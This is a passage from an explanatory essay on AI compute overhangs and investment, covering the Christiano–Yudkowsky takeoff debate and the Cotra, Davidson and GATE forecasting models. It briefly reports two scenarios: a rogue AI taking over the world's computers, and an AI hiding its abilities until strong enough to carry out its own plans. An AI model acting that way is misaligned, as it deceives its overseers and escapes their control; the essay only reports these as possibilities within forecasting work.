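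A twentyfold rise in 34 months averages about 2.9-fold a year, which is within the fourfold limit that follows from Christiano's halving rule. But the rise was not steady. For two and a half years the most expensive published runs cost between $2 million and $5 million, and the next one, GPT-4, cost $40 million. In January 2023 Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found that the cost of large-scale runs had been growing by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, a rate at which a hundredfold rise takes ten years. It listed a $3.27 million run as the most expensive known, six weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4.

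Publication dates make the lag look longer than it was, since OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. That was before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT's success can't have caused the training run. OpenAI already believed in scaling and paid for the run before the public showed much interest.

Disbelief probably doesn't explain the whole delay, because even an executive who was fully convinced by GPT-3 would have struggled to assemble a cluster like GPT-4's within months. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times the cost attributed to the training run itself. By Jones's rough figures, $800 million is comparable to Nvidia's data-centre sales for a whole quarter of 2020. The predicted breakdown of the scaling laws did not prevent further scaling, since GPT-4 used about 24 times the amount of compute at which OpenAI's researchers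 had expected the laws to break down.

### Early and late overhangs

Jones was right that companies could afford far larger training runs, but misjudged how soon they would pay for them. An overhang existed in 2020, which refutes any version of the argument that assumes profit-seeking companies never leave such an opportunity unused. Christiano's conclusion depends on the weaker claim that companies use up the opportunity before transformative AI comes within reach.

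Whether the 2020 overhang was a late one depends on how much more compute transformative AI required. If it required a run costing 100 times as much as GPT-3, the overhang was already late, since a single decision at Google could have closed the whole gap. If it required a run costing 100,000 times as much, the same decision would have left a factor of 1,000 to cover, and developers would have had to cover it starting from a much higher level of spending. Nobody knew in 2020 which case was closer to the truth. Jones thought it plausible that 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would be enough to surpass people at a wide range of work, and on that assumption it was reasonable to worry.

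The delay also gives a rough measure of how fast investors respond. After GPT-3 gave public evidence that larger models worked, spending on the largest run took about three years to rise twentyfold and five to rise a hundredfold. At that pace, an overhang that opens ten years before transformative AI could largely close in time, but one that opens two years before would mostly remain.

How much of the overhang GPT-4 used up depends on the spending ceiling. Jones thought one company could spend $1 billion, which is 500 times the cost of training GPT-3 and 25 times the cost of training GPT-4. Measured in orders of magnitude, developers had closed about half the gap to that ceiling. With an Apollo-sized ceiling of $1 trillion, the headroom fell from 500,000 times the training cost to 25,000 times, so they had closed less than a quarter of the gap. The ceiling can also rise. If AI companies become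 richer as fast as their training runs become more expensive, the headroom stays the same even though spending grows every year.

In July 2021, somebody asked Branwen whether GPT-3 had consumed the hardware overhang. He answered that it had used up only the part that fits into a small industrial research budget. A much larger model, he said, would need much more money, though still only about a tenth of what a drug company loses on one failed drug. He also listed overhangs that GPT-3 had not touched, such as the savings from compressing a trained model and the computers around the world that a rogue AI could take over. He thought many of these were still growing.

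## 2021: the Christiano–Yudkowsky debate on profits and investment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, had defended the idea of a sudden takeoff against the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. On 14 September 2021, he read Christiano's essay in a chat channel and typed out his objections as he went. He and Christiano began a live discussion that evening and resumed it on 20 September. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra joined the next day.

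In some of Yudkowsky's scenarios, spending jumps late, after a breakthrough, which the argument rules out. He wrote that an AI only slightly worse than the decisive one may well exist without producing the exciting result that makes a board of directors put $100 million into scaling. In another scenario, the developers see a system improving itself, get excited and give it ten times as much computing time. Yudkowsky offered these as possibilities the essay had not excluded, not as forecasts.

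How much such a jump matters depends on how well money can substitute for research. Yudkowsky guessed that doubling hardware brings AI forward by about three months, while Christiano guessed about a year. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so it would bring AI forward by about two and a half years on Yudkowsky's guess and ten years on Christiano's. A late compute overhang would therefore undermine Christiano's view of a gradual transition more than Yudkowsky's view of a sudden one, which relies mainly on better software.

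### What Christiano expected to see

Christiano thought the world was spending perhaps $1 billion a year on the technologies most relevant to AGI. He expected this to rise until skilled labour, rather than money, was the main limit. Later in the discussion with Yudkowsky, he used broader categories, estimating about $10 billion a year for AI research and development and about $100 billion for hardware. He was betting that spending would eventually reach "something more like trillions", and thought accounting problems and a shortage of well-informed investors would keep it from going higher.

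Yudkowsky kept asking what all this would look like before the end. Christiano gave several markers of a world in which things had become crazy:

- Google spends hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research and development.
- Semiconductor manufacturing expands massively.
- Buyers bid up the prices of inputs.
- The valuations of AI companies soar on speculation, and this finances a flow of money into AI research, chips and new clusters that amounts to a significant fraction of gross world product.

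He thought AI revenue would probably be in the trillions by then, but that hope of future profit would drive most of the investment. He estimated that Google was already about 1% of the US economy, and in this scenario Google and its peers would make up 10–20%. He expected new manufacturing capacity to go into computers rather than a general industrial boom, so steel production would probably stay flat.

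A week later, Christiano and Yudkowsky compared figures for the size of the final effort. Christiano and colleagues discussed a case in which Google spends $100 billion on training one model, a figure he considered only slightly high. He put the whole project of building transformative AI, including chip factories and data centres, at around $10 trillion, but admitted that he had first read Yudkowsky's guess that he would say $10 trillion. Yudkowsky said he would start to be surprised if AGI attracted more investment than a single advanced chip factory. If spending on particular AGI projects passed $50 billion, he said, an observer should begin to lean weakly towards Christiano's view. Spending of $10 trillion would be perhaps 20 times as likely on Christiano's view as on his own, so an observer who started at even odds would then be about 95% confident in Christiano's.

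Christiano expected that by the time AI took over improving AI, hardware, software and the research behind them would account for 10–20% of GDP. Even if people gave up everything else, spending could then grow at most five- to tenfold, a limit that the 2018 essay did not give.

Christiano's forecast also includes a thousandfold rise in spending, from $1 billion to $1 trillion a year, which the halving rule permits over five years. He and Yudkowsky could therefore both expect a rise of that size, but Christiano denied that most of it would come at the end.

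### Leaps where little had been invested

Yudkowsky's favourite example of sudden progress was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Christiano attributed the suddenness to the fact that hardly anybody had been paying for better Go programs. Things on which people have spent little are easier to improve, because the cheap improvements are still available. If an individual programmer holds the record and a large laboratory then enters the field, several years of progress can arrive at once. He said a field could avoid such jumps without trillions of dollars of investment, as long as large laboratories were already competing in it.

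Christiano also tried to estimate how far AlphaGo Zero was ahead of the trend in Go programs, which had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, a rating based on players' results against each other. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that was 16 years of progress in five years, which put it 11 years ahead. Some of this lead came from extra hardware, and some from a bias in ratings based on programs playing against themselves. Christiano first put the lead at five or six years, then at seven to nine, and finally at about ten.

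A ten-year jump is on the border of what AI Impacts considers large, and a jump of that size to transformative AI would remove most of the warning that Christiano expected people to have. His case therefore depends heavily on the claim that AGI, unlike Go, will not be a neglected field.

Yudkowsky objected that companies had been investing billions in better software when AlphaGo appeared, even if no other team of 15 people with access to Google's chips was building a Go program. Christiano replied that general software spending was irrelevant to Go. He said the analogy would work only if people neglected the problem of gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, which he found hard to believe. In areas where many people worked, such as translation, image recognition and self-driving cars, he saw slow, laborious progress and no big jumps.

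Christiano accepted that if heavy investment makes progress smooth, progress should be less smooth when the investment comes late. He expected AI's output to double about once a year until AI overtook human researchers, and then in six months, three months and so on. But he conceded to Yudkowsky and Cotra that a big, accelerating ramp-up of human investment "right around the end" would shorten even the one-year doubling. He thought this would require self-improving AI to resemble Go, with spending going from a few individuals to $10 billion at Google within a few years. He also thought a fast takeoff became significantly more likely the further the real cost of the project fell below $10 trillion.

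Christiano had made a similar concession in the first discussion. He said his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if people jumped from $100 billion of research and development "ever" to $1 trillion in a single year. The $100 billion is a running total, so the size of the annual rise depends on how that spending was spread over time. If spending had been growing fourfold a year, about $75 billion of it would fall in the latest year, and $1 trillion the next year would be a 13-fold rise. If it had been spread evenly over ten years, the rise would be a hundredfold. Both are far above the fourfold rise that the halving rule allows.

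The same evening, Christiano also said he thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what AI could do, and then one day became willing. One example would be a ban that was later repealed. Some of the overhang would then be in unused AI, and high spending would not prevent it.

### Products that almost work

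Yudkowsky disputed the premise of early value, arguing that a small change in a machine can make an enormous difference to what it is good for. His example was a nuclear pile, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split more atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splittings that each splitting causes. After 10,000 rounds, a chain reaction with a factor of 0.999 shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its original strength, while one with a factor of 1.001 becomes about 22,000 times stronger. The physicists who built the first critical pile had an almost critical one an hour earlier, but almost critical piles produce very little power.

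AI might have a similar threshold between systems whose self-improvements die out and systems whose self-improvements build on each other. Christiano answered by asking how long a given AI, working alone, would need to reach runaway improvement. He guessed that this time was halving every year, so an AI that needed a day would come about five years after one that needed a month. Cotra suggested that both men believed in a threshold at which the time drops from infinity to something finite. Yudkowsky expected the time to be short from the start, while Christiano expected it to be long at first and fall steadily.

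This doesn't by itself give investors anything to buy. Christiano said that nobody was building such a system in 2021 because it would be uselessly slow even if it worked. The early value has to come from AI that helps human researchers, and he expected people and AI together to be faster than AI alone for most of the way. On this account, AI that doubles the whole field's speed is already extremely valuable, even though it still needs people.

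Yudkowsky's other example was a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations well but is "economically almost worthless". Cities with fenced roads and no human drivers could use such cars, but nobody was building those cities. He thought GPT-3 similarly had few applications because it was not quite right and not quite complete. Christiano thought instead that being dumb held GPT-3 back much more than failing to cover every case did.

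The distinction matters for revenue because a product that has to cover every case may earn nothing until the last gap closes, while one that only has to become less dumb can win more customers with each improvement. Which kind a product is depends on how much harm its mistakes do. A self-driving car that fails once in a hundred situations will soon crash, but a programmer can delete a bad line of suggested code and still save time overall.

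Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about the prospects of Codex, the code-writing model that OpenAI had just released. Christiano expected its value to be modest compared with the cost of research, starting below $10 million a year and then doubling annually. Yudkowsky said he could not claim to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. Even Christiano's forecast implies slow growth by the standards of this argument, since annual doubling from $10 million takes almost seven years to reach $1 billion and almost 17 to reach $1 trillion. For trillions to flow into AI before the late 2030s, the money would have to come in response to many such products, or from investors who spent well ahead of revenue.

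Yudkowsky also asked Christiano to name a company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and is now worth a tenth as much, or a cryptocurrency that preceded Bitcoin by a year and did a tenth of its transactions. Christiano wanted more important examples, and thought Bitcoin was small even compared with the AI of 2021. He said it surprised him when research produced something worth vastly more than it cost, but that a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case chosen because it had succeeded. This standard is weaker than smooth progress in each product, but it is all premise 1 needs, because investors can respond to an industry that is profitable on average.

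### Profits that regulators would block

Yudkowsky also argued that regulation could keep useful AI from earning money. People could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, but then spent years getting permission to use it, so faster design was worth little. He suggested that the company that ends the world will be able to build a true self-driving car, but that the world will end a few years before regulators would have approved it. He thought an innovation had to be clever enough to get around the rules, as Bitcoin was, to succeed economically. He therefore expected investment to rise rapidly mainly if there were some way to make huge profits from AI that regulators could not effectively prohibit.

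*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this disagreement contingent, because either side could be right whatever the underlying course of AI progress. The essay mentions another contingent reason early effects might not appear, which is that an AI with plans of its own could hide its abilities until it was strong enough to carry out those plans.

Christiano replied that growth would begin elsewhere, in factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into a data centre. Some jurisdictions might refuse to build these things, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. He considered housing and healthcare, which Yudkowsky kept bringing up, slow industries that mattered little to the early stages of growth. In the Christiano and colleagues discussion, Cotra added that Google already used machine learning to share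 out work among its AI chips. Yudkowsky replied that this application would soon reach its limit. Cotra agreed, but had meant only that nobody had stopped Google from doing it and that probably nobody would stop better versions.

This reply works better for investment than for world output. Regulation can keep AI out of hospitals and building sites, and so out of much of GDP, without giving technology companies a reason to stop buying chips. Yudkowsky himself could imagine AI companions becoming a hundred-billion-dollar industry within ten years, even if AGI was not yet near. His point about competition, which Jones had also raised, is a bigger problem for the argument from profit. Companies that sell similar coding assistants may keep little of the value they create, and he added that better technology may not change this.

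By the end of the first evening, Christiano had concluded that revenue could not settle their disagreement. Yudkowsky thought a model that ended the world might come out of nowhere, but he did not really expect that of a model that earned a lot of money. He granted that someone might profit from selling a superhuman translator for six months before the end, but he didn't see why that would help. Strong early revenue therefore supports premise 1 but is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view of the end.

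Weak revenue would have been more informative. Christiano said he would take it as significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view if AI stayed small overall, or if it looked very smart but added little value. He also did not expect Google to run giant projects to automate itself without large effects on the wider economy.

### Money on the wrong path

Yudkowsky's objection to the second premise was that even if the trillions arrived, they might not go to the approach that matters. The day after the first discussion, he wrote that inventors very often succeed where investment is too thin for efforts to overlap. He compared the Wright brothers' aeroplane with all spending on better ways to travel, and the first nuclear pile with all military research. In his view, a trillion dollars could go into what looks like AI research while the decisive system is "a weird prototype off to one side".

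Yudkowsky borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's notion of secrets, meaning things that people could find out but that few yet know. He read Christiano's position as implying that no secret would let somebody spend $1 billion on the key path before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. He thought this would require unusually well-informed investors who could all see which direction led to AGI. He allowed that this might happen, as it had in chip manufacturing, but he did not see how anyone could know it in advance. Steven Byrnes later developed a version of the same objection.

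The objection changes the denominator used to calculate spending headroom. If the industry spends $1 trillion a year and the world could raise $2 trillion, headroom for AI as a whole is a factor of two. If only $100 million goes into the method that works, headroom for that method is a factor of 20,000. A large AI company could supply part of that increase by moving chips from other work, without new investors.

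Christiano answered that a new method usually starts out bad. Few people worked on the Wright brothers' aeroplane at first because it had to improve a lot before it mattered, and flying became more like an industry as it improved. He thought deep learning had already passed through this stage. Companies were raising tens of billions of dollars, the direction was clear to more and more people, and a typical new idea improved a model no more than a modest increase in its size did.

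The atomic bomb was the hardest case for Christiano. He described the outer limit of what seemed plausible as somebody spending $100 billion for a chance at a decisive advantage. He first said that the bomb came from a country that was outspending practically everyone else on weapons, and that it took a large fraction of that country's weapons budget. He then corrected himself, saying that the United States accounted for only about 35% of the world's munitions spending and that the Manhattan Project was only a couple of percent of the total. The correction helps Yudkowsky because it means that the decisive project had almost no funding until a few years before it succeeded, despite very heavy spending on weapons.

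How crowded a field looks also depends on where its boundaries are drawn. One reader of the debate noted that few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers began, but that flight including balloons and airships was fairly crowded. After any surprise, someone can say that the winning method was a small field of its own. Christiano gave a firmer commitment in November, when Yudkowsky asked whether his view depended on AGI coming from the mainstream. He agreed that something like this was essential, and said that whatever led to transformative AI would have far more work behind it than language models had in 2021. He estimated that language models were then still three or four orders of magnitude smaller than semiconductors.

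### Investors who react late

Investors can also be slow when the facts are public. Markets fell on 20 September over the troubles of Evergrande, an indebted Chinese property developer, and Yudkowsky remarked that he had been reading about the company several weeks earlier. He thought markets had also reacted late to Covid-19 and the American mortgage crisis. Trading shares is much easier than entering the chip industry, so he saw no reason to expect investment in AI to be earlier or smoother.

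Christiano replied that the market had fallen 1.5% between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky dismissed moves of that size as noise and said he had meant the larger swings closer to Evergrande itself.

The example is weak evidence about compute. A delay of several weeks would hardly matter to an argument in which investors have years to respond. Prices should jump on surprising news even in a perfectly efficient market, so a sharp fall doesn't show that anybody was slow. But this also limits how much market efficiency supports Christiano's argument. If the news about AI arrives suddenly, well-informed investors will respond suddenly, and spending can jump even if nobody has made a mistake. Investors will spend early only if they have evidence early, so the second premise depends on the first.

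Nvidia was a more relevant case. Christiano believed that the company's lead let it sell its chips at a tenfold markup, and Yudkowsky asked how that could last if competitors pursue profits. Christiano replied that Nvidia had not sold many chips, especially for uses other than games, so rivals had had little profit to gain. He predicted that they would erode the markup. He also admitted that he had wrongly expected Google to compete harder for this market, which suggests that even a rich and capable company can fail to pursue a visible profit for some time.

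John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who commented on the debate, thought that many of these examples were about whether market efficiency is a taut constraint. Economists call a constraint taut if it limits what happens and slack if there is room to spare. In his reading, Christiano thinks market efficiency is taut, so that no large profit stays unclaimed for long, while Yudkowsky thinks it isn't, or at least not in the way that a slow takeoff needs. Historical cases are useful to the extent that they show how taut that constraint has been.

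On that reading, share prices are a poor guide because thousands of traders can correct a price, but only a few companies could have corrected the neglect of large language models after GPT-3. Christiano could accept that the constraint was slack in 2020, since he expected the world to become more efficient about AI as the sums involved grew. But examples from mature industries cannot show that the constraint will tighten in time.

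### Short timelines as a sign of underinvestment

The debate moved some readers towards Yudkowsky. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a slow takeoff a 69% chance, but the figure fell by about 4% after the debate. In a small survey with a scale from 1 (strong agreement with Christiano) to 9 (strong agreement with Yudkowsky), the median answer moved from 5 to 7.

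Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, had reached a position close to Yudkowsky's by a different route. He thought it more likely than Christiano did that developers needed only a few more orders of magnitude of compute, using the ideas of the time, to build something extremely powerful. If fewer than seven orders of magnitude were enough, he argued, the AI industry was not an efficient market, because it was passing up an enormous opportunity. He also argued that if human-level AGI were to arrive in 2030, Christiano's view implied that world output should double between 2025 and 2028 and again in 2029, and that growth should probably have been accelerating already when he wrote. He saw no sign of such acceleration.

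One can resolve the conflict by doubting either the early date or the slow takeoff. Kokotajlo said that Cotra and Christiano mostly doubted the early date and that he mostly doubted the slow takeoff, though everyone did a little of both. He also recalled Christiano saying that AGI within ten years would probably mean a fast takeoff, and invited correction. In a September discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano was asked about 2025 and said that if the world changed beyond recognition by then, his prediction would have been wrong because some of its important assumptions would have failed.

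Kokotajlo's inference is stronger for smaller amounts of compute. If three more orders of magnitude were enough, one large company could have paid for them, and the industry was clearly underinvesting. Seven orders of magnitude, at Jones's price for GPT-3, would have cost $50 trillion, or about half of gross world product, which nobody could have paid in 2021. Near the top of Kokotajlo's range, even perfectly rational investors had to wait for cheaper chips.

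The conflict is also sharper for world output than for spending. If the cost of the largest training run grew fourfold a year from $5 million in 2020, it would reach about $5 trillion in 2030, or about $200 billion at the 2.9-fold annual rate between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Ten years can therefore be enough to use up most of the room to increase spending, but it is probably too short for the economy to complete a four-year doubling first. An early AGI would be strong evidence against a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, but it would imply a late compute overhang only if spending had also lagged behind.

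Kokotajlo complained that the debate as a whole, including his own writing, contained a great many historical analogies and very little modelling of how the process would work.

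## 2020 to 2025: models of how spending responds to AI progress

Some of the modelling that Kokotajlo missed already existed, and more followed. Cotra had drafted a quantitative forecast in 2020, Davidson published an economic model of takeoff in 2023, and Epoch AI released GATE in 2025. All three treat AI's abilities as a function of effective compute, so each needs a rule for how much is spent on compute and when. Cotra fixed a spending schedule in advance. In Davidson's model, investment accelerates once AI is useful enough, and in GATE, investment is the amount that a planner who could see the future would choose as best.

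### A schedule set in advance

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when somebody would be able to afford to train transformative AI (TAI). Cotra estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then projected how much computation the largest training run could buy each year. The spending part of that projection is a simple rule:

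spending in year *t* = $1 billion × 2^((*t* − 2025)/2), up to 1% of GDP

GDP here is that of the leading economy, which Cotra assumed would grow by 3% a year. Davidson puts the ceiling at about $200 billion. Spending that starts at $1 billion and doubles every two years reaches that ceiling in about 15 years, so it stops rising quickly around 2040 and then grows only as fast as the economy.

Cotra's schedule starts faster than its two-year doubling suggests. GPT-3 cost a few million dollars in 2020, so reaching $1 billion by 2025 meant roughly tripling the cost of the largest run every year. Growth then slows to 1.4-fold a year. In effect, Cotra forecast that developers would quickly use up the cheap part of the overhang that worried Jones and then slow down. Epoch AI estimates that no run cost as much as $200 million until July 2025, so the forecast of rapid early growth was somewhat optimistic.

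The rule doesn't depend on what AI can do, so systems that automate a fifth of the economy attract exactly as much money as systems that automate none of it. This simplification is tolerable for estimating a date, but it means that Cotra's forecast assumes how investors respond. The forecast also rules out a thousandfold jump by assumption, since the ceiling is only about 200 times the 2025 figure.

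### A trigger at 6% of tasks

Davidson doubted that spending would stay on such a schedule once people saw what AI was worth. In his model, published by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, investment grows at roughly its current pace until AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. Then the world "wakes up" and investment grows faster. AI can "readily" automate a task if organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes and could do so within a year. People earn about $50 trillion a year for their work, so 6% is roughly $3 trillion a year of work that AI could take over. This is a high threshold for an argument about early investment, because AI could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year without reaching it.

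After the trigger, several kinds of investment speed up:

- The labour and equipment that go into hardware research grow by 17% a year instead of 4%, until hardware research takes 1% of world output.
- The labour that goes into software research grows by 25% a year instead of 20%.
- World spending on AI compute doubles about every three years. Davidson bases this on semiconductor revenue, the time it takes to build a chip factory and the growth of munitions production in wartime.
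- The share of the world's AI compute that goes into the largest training run roughly triples every year until it reaches a cap. Within a few years it is about a tenth.

The cost of the largest run can rise to about 1% of world output, or roughly $1 trillion, though in most simulations AI can do all cognitive tasks before then. (The tripling may be a slip. Davidson also gives it as a growth rate of 72%, which with continuous compounding is only a doubling, and the doubling fits the model's overall speeds better.)

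The largest run's share grows by far the fastest, and raising it requires no new chips. When Davidson wrote, that share could still grow by three to four orders of magnitude, and he expected one or two of those to remain by 2030. World spending on compute would take 30 years to grow a thousandfold if it doubled every three years. So a late jump in compute in this model would come mainly from developers moving chips from other work.

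Extra spending also takes a long time to improve the chips themselves. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produces about five doublings of computation per dollar. But cumulative spending includes everything spent in earlier decades, so its growth rate changes slowly when annual spending speeds up. If growth in annual spending suddenly rises from 5% to 17%, growth in the cumulative total takes about eight years to pass 10%.

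### Whether the investment rates matter

In Davidson's best-guess scenario, it takes about 12 years to get from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them, if rising human investment is the only driver. This falls to about five years if AI also helps with research and raises economic output. Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with parameters drawn from plausible ranges. The median was just under three years, with a tenth of the runs taking less than ten months and a tenth taking more than 12 years.

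Davidson varied each parameter between a cautious and an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The seven parameters that most affect takeoff time include the computation needed to train AI that can do everything, the gap between the two levels of AI, and the returns to software research. They do not include the 6% trigger or any growth rate of investment.

Spending still matters, because the parameter at the top of the list, the computation needed for full automation, affects takeoff time partly by determining how much room developers have left to raise spending. If AI capable of full automation is relatively easy to train, developers reach the 20% level while the largest run still uses a tiny share of the world's chips, and they can close much of the remaining gap by raising that share. When Davidson lowered the median requirement 100,000-fold, the median takeoff shortened from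 2.9 years to 1.7. Takeoffs of less than a year came mostly from simulations with a small gap and plenty of room to raise the share, or with research already heavily automated. In this model, takeoff time depends more on how much room to raise spending is left at the 20% level than on exactly how fast investors use it.

The analysis also can't show that investors will respond at all, because the model assumes Premise 2 and simulates what follows from it. Davidson lists as a limitation that the model doesn't represent anyone's incentives to invest, and calls its assumptions about spending before and after the trigger "hacky".

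Davidson argues that three beliefs are hard to hold together: that AI will be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year before it can do everything, that full automation does not require an extremely large training run, and that decades will pass between AI becoming that valuable and full automation. If AI is that valuable, it will attract heavy investment and speed up its own development, so the remaining gap will shrink quickly. This challenges the expectation that early investment will give the world plenty of time. Davidson presents the argument partly as a reply to Christiano, who may be right that progress will be continuous even if the whole transition takes only a few years.

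Comparing Davidson's forecast with Cotra's shows roughly how much the response of spending speeds up automation. With the same estimates of the computation required, Davidson's median date for full automation is 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's. Davidson attributes about six years of speed-up to help from AI systems and about two to faster growth in spending. Some of the other changes make the date earlier and others make it later.

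Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a partial test of both forecasts, a 2025 review in which John Crox compared their assumptions with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had been fairly close on willingness to spend and the price of computation, but they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. With Epoch AI's figures, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030. Forecasting spending well therefore did little to prevent a large error in forecasting AI.

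### What a late jump does to a four-year transition

Davidson's best guess is that AI that can do all cognitive tasks requires four orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI that can do a fifth of them. If, for illustration, better hardware and algorithms add 0.6 orders of magnitude a year and rising spending adds 0.4, developers would cross that gap in four years.

If spending on the largest run jumps a thousandfold on the first day and then stays at its ceiling, it supplies three orders of magnitude at once. Hardware and algorithms have to supply the fourth, which takes about 1.7 years at 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. The jump shortens the transition by more than half, and most of the time it removes is time in which people could have watched AI go from doing a fifth of all cognitive work to doing most of it. *GATE* assumes that the share of tasks AI can do rises linearly with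 the logarithm of effective compute. Each order of magnitude then adds 20 percentage points, so the jump takes AI from 20% of tasks to 80% in a single training run.

The result depends on how much headroom remains when AI reaches the 20% level:

| Spending headroom at the 20% level | Years to cross if spending rises gradually | Years to cross if spending jumps at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 6.7 |
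| Tenfold | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 40-fold | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Hundredfold | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Thousandfold | 4.0 | 1.7 |

Gradual growth over four years raises spending about 40-fold. If headroom is smaller than that, developers reach the spending ceiling before the transition ends, and it ends at the same time whether they spend the money early or late. A jump in spending shortens the transition only if it exceeds the increase that gradual growth would have produced. Early investment therefore doesn't have to use up all the headroom to keep the transition from becoming shorter than four years, although even a tenfold jump would take AI abruptly from 20% of tasks to 40%.

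If developers have a thousandfold headroom, waiting makes the change more abrupt. Suppose spending rises gradually for the first 1.7 years, and then the remaining headroom of about 215-fold goes into one run. AI becomes able to do all tasks on the same date as before, but it goes from about half of them to all of them in one step.

A jump in spending also shortens the transition under other growth rates. The slide presentation *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* estimates that over the previous decade spending added about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, cheaper compute 0.1 and algorithms 0.4. At those rates, crossing the gap still takes four years, or two with a thousandfold jump in spending. The presentation projects that during the crossing, spending growth will slow to 0.3, while AI's help with research will raise the contribution of cheaper compute to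 0.2 and that of algorithms to 0.8. The crossing then takes 3.1 years without a jump and one year with it. So even if spending grows steadily throughout, fast algorithmic progress alone could make the transition shorter than the illustrative four years.

### An investor who can see the future

Davidson's investors react to what AI can already do. In *GATE* a planner for the whole world economy knows in advance how compute will translate into automation, and divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI hardware and research so as to maximise

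∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × (c(t)^(1 − η) − 1)/(1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person and g is population growth. The discount rate β is 5% a year by default, and η, set at 1.45, determines how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The planner invests in AI whenever the extra consumption the investment eventually brings, discounted in this way, is worth more than the consumption given up now.

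This is an extreme version of Christiano's forecast that people would see AGI coming and invest heavily, because the planner invests before AI produces much.

Epoch AI's March 2025 announcement of *GATE* reported that, under the model's default settings, it is optimal to devote 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI immediately. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) gave a figure of $25 trillion for 2025, or 24% of world output. That is 125 times the model's starting estimate of actual spending on compute, which is about $200 billion a year and is based loosely on what the major AI companies spent in 2024. OpenAI's Stargate project, a $500 billion commitment, equals 2% of the $25 trillion.

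Investors have a large financial incentive to bring full automation forward. Potlogea and Ho note that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that automated everything would capture much of that. By a rough estimate, achieving full automation six months sooner would be worth up to $25 trillion, not counting any growth that followed.

Potlogea and Ho offer several reasons why nobody was investing on this scale. AI companies can't keep all the benefits of their research, since competitors copy it. But when they had the planner see only a tenth of the effect of research spending, the initial investment hardly changed. Adding doubt about whether full automation was possible made more difference. With a 50% chance that automation would stall at 30% of tasks, the initial investment fell to about 15% of world output, which is still around $16 trillion. They also mention expected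 regulation, punitive taxes on AI profits, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and habits such as conformism and a bias towards expecting normal life to continue. Finally, the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

That last possibility deserves a lot of weight. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The planner also doesn't have to raise money, and it counts everybody's gains, so the competition for profits that worried Jones and Yudkowsky doesn't affect its decisions. Potlogea and Ho still take the result as some evidence that the world was investing too little.

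Both readings are a problem for premise 2. If the model is roughly right, investors in 2025 were passing up an opportunity about a hundred times larger than the one they were taking, and there was a compute overhang that AI developers could have used if investors had changed their minds. If the investors were right, the model's eager planner is a poor guide to how real capital responds. Potlogea and Ho can't say which explanation accounts for most of the gap.

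Other economists have instead used investment to infer how much AI will contribute to growth. Wachter and Wachter, in a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, do this by combining data on actual investment with a model of rare productivity booms. They reason that companies' spending reveals their expectations. This method assumes that spending responds sensibly to expectations, so it can't be used to test that assumption.

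### How quickly money can become chips

GATE's planner does not simply buy as much hardware as $25 trillion would pay for at ordinary prices, because the model makes rapid expansion expensive. Let V be what the world's existing AI hardware would cost at normal prices, and let x be the amount of new hardware bought in a year as a share of that stock. The cost is

spending = V × [(1 + a × x)^χ − 1] / (χ × a)

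For compute, the default timescale *a* is two years and the default exponent χ is 4. For ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery, the model's costs rise only with the square of investment, and the timescale is one year. With the default values for compute, the formula gives the following.

| New hardware in a year, as a share of the existing stock | Price paid, as a multiple of the normal price | Total spending, as a multiple of V |
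|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.75 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 200% | 39 | 78 |
| 500% | 366 | 1,830 |

Spending rises almost a thousandfold from the first row to the last, but buyers get only ten times as much hardware because most of the money goes into bidding up prices and paying for hurried construction. A thousandfold jump in the world's spending could therefore increase the yearly supply of hardware by only one order of magnitude.

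These values are judgments more than measurements. *GATE* allows an exponent between 3 and 5 and a timescale between one and four years, and argues that chip supply must be harder to expand than ordinary capital because it depends on specialised machines, materials and packaging. A thousandfold rise in spending from the same starting point buys about 25 times as much hardware under the mildest combination of values and about five times as much under the harshest. Spending therefore grows much faster than hardware across the whole range, though this result depends on the general form of the equation.

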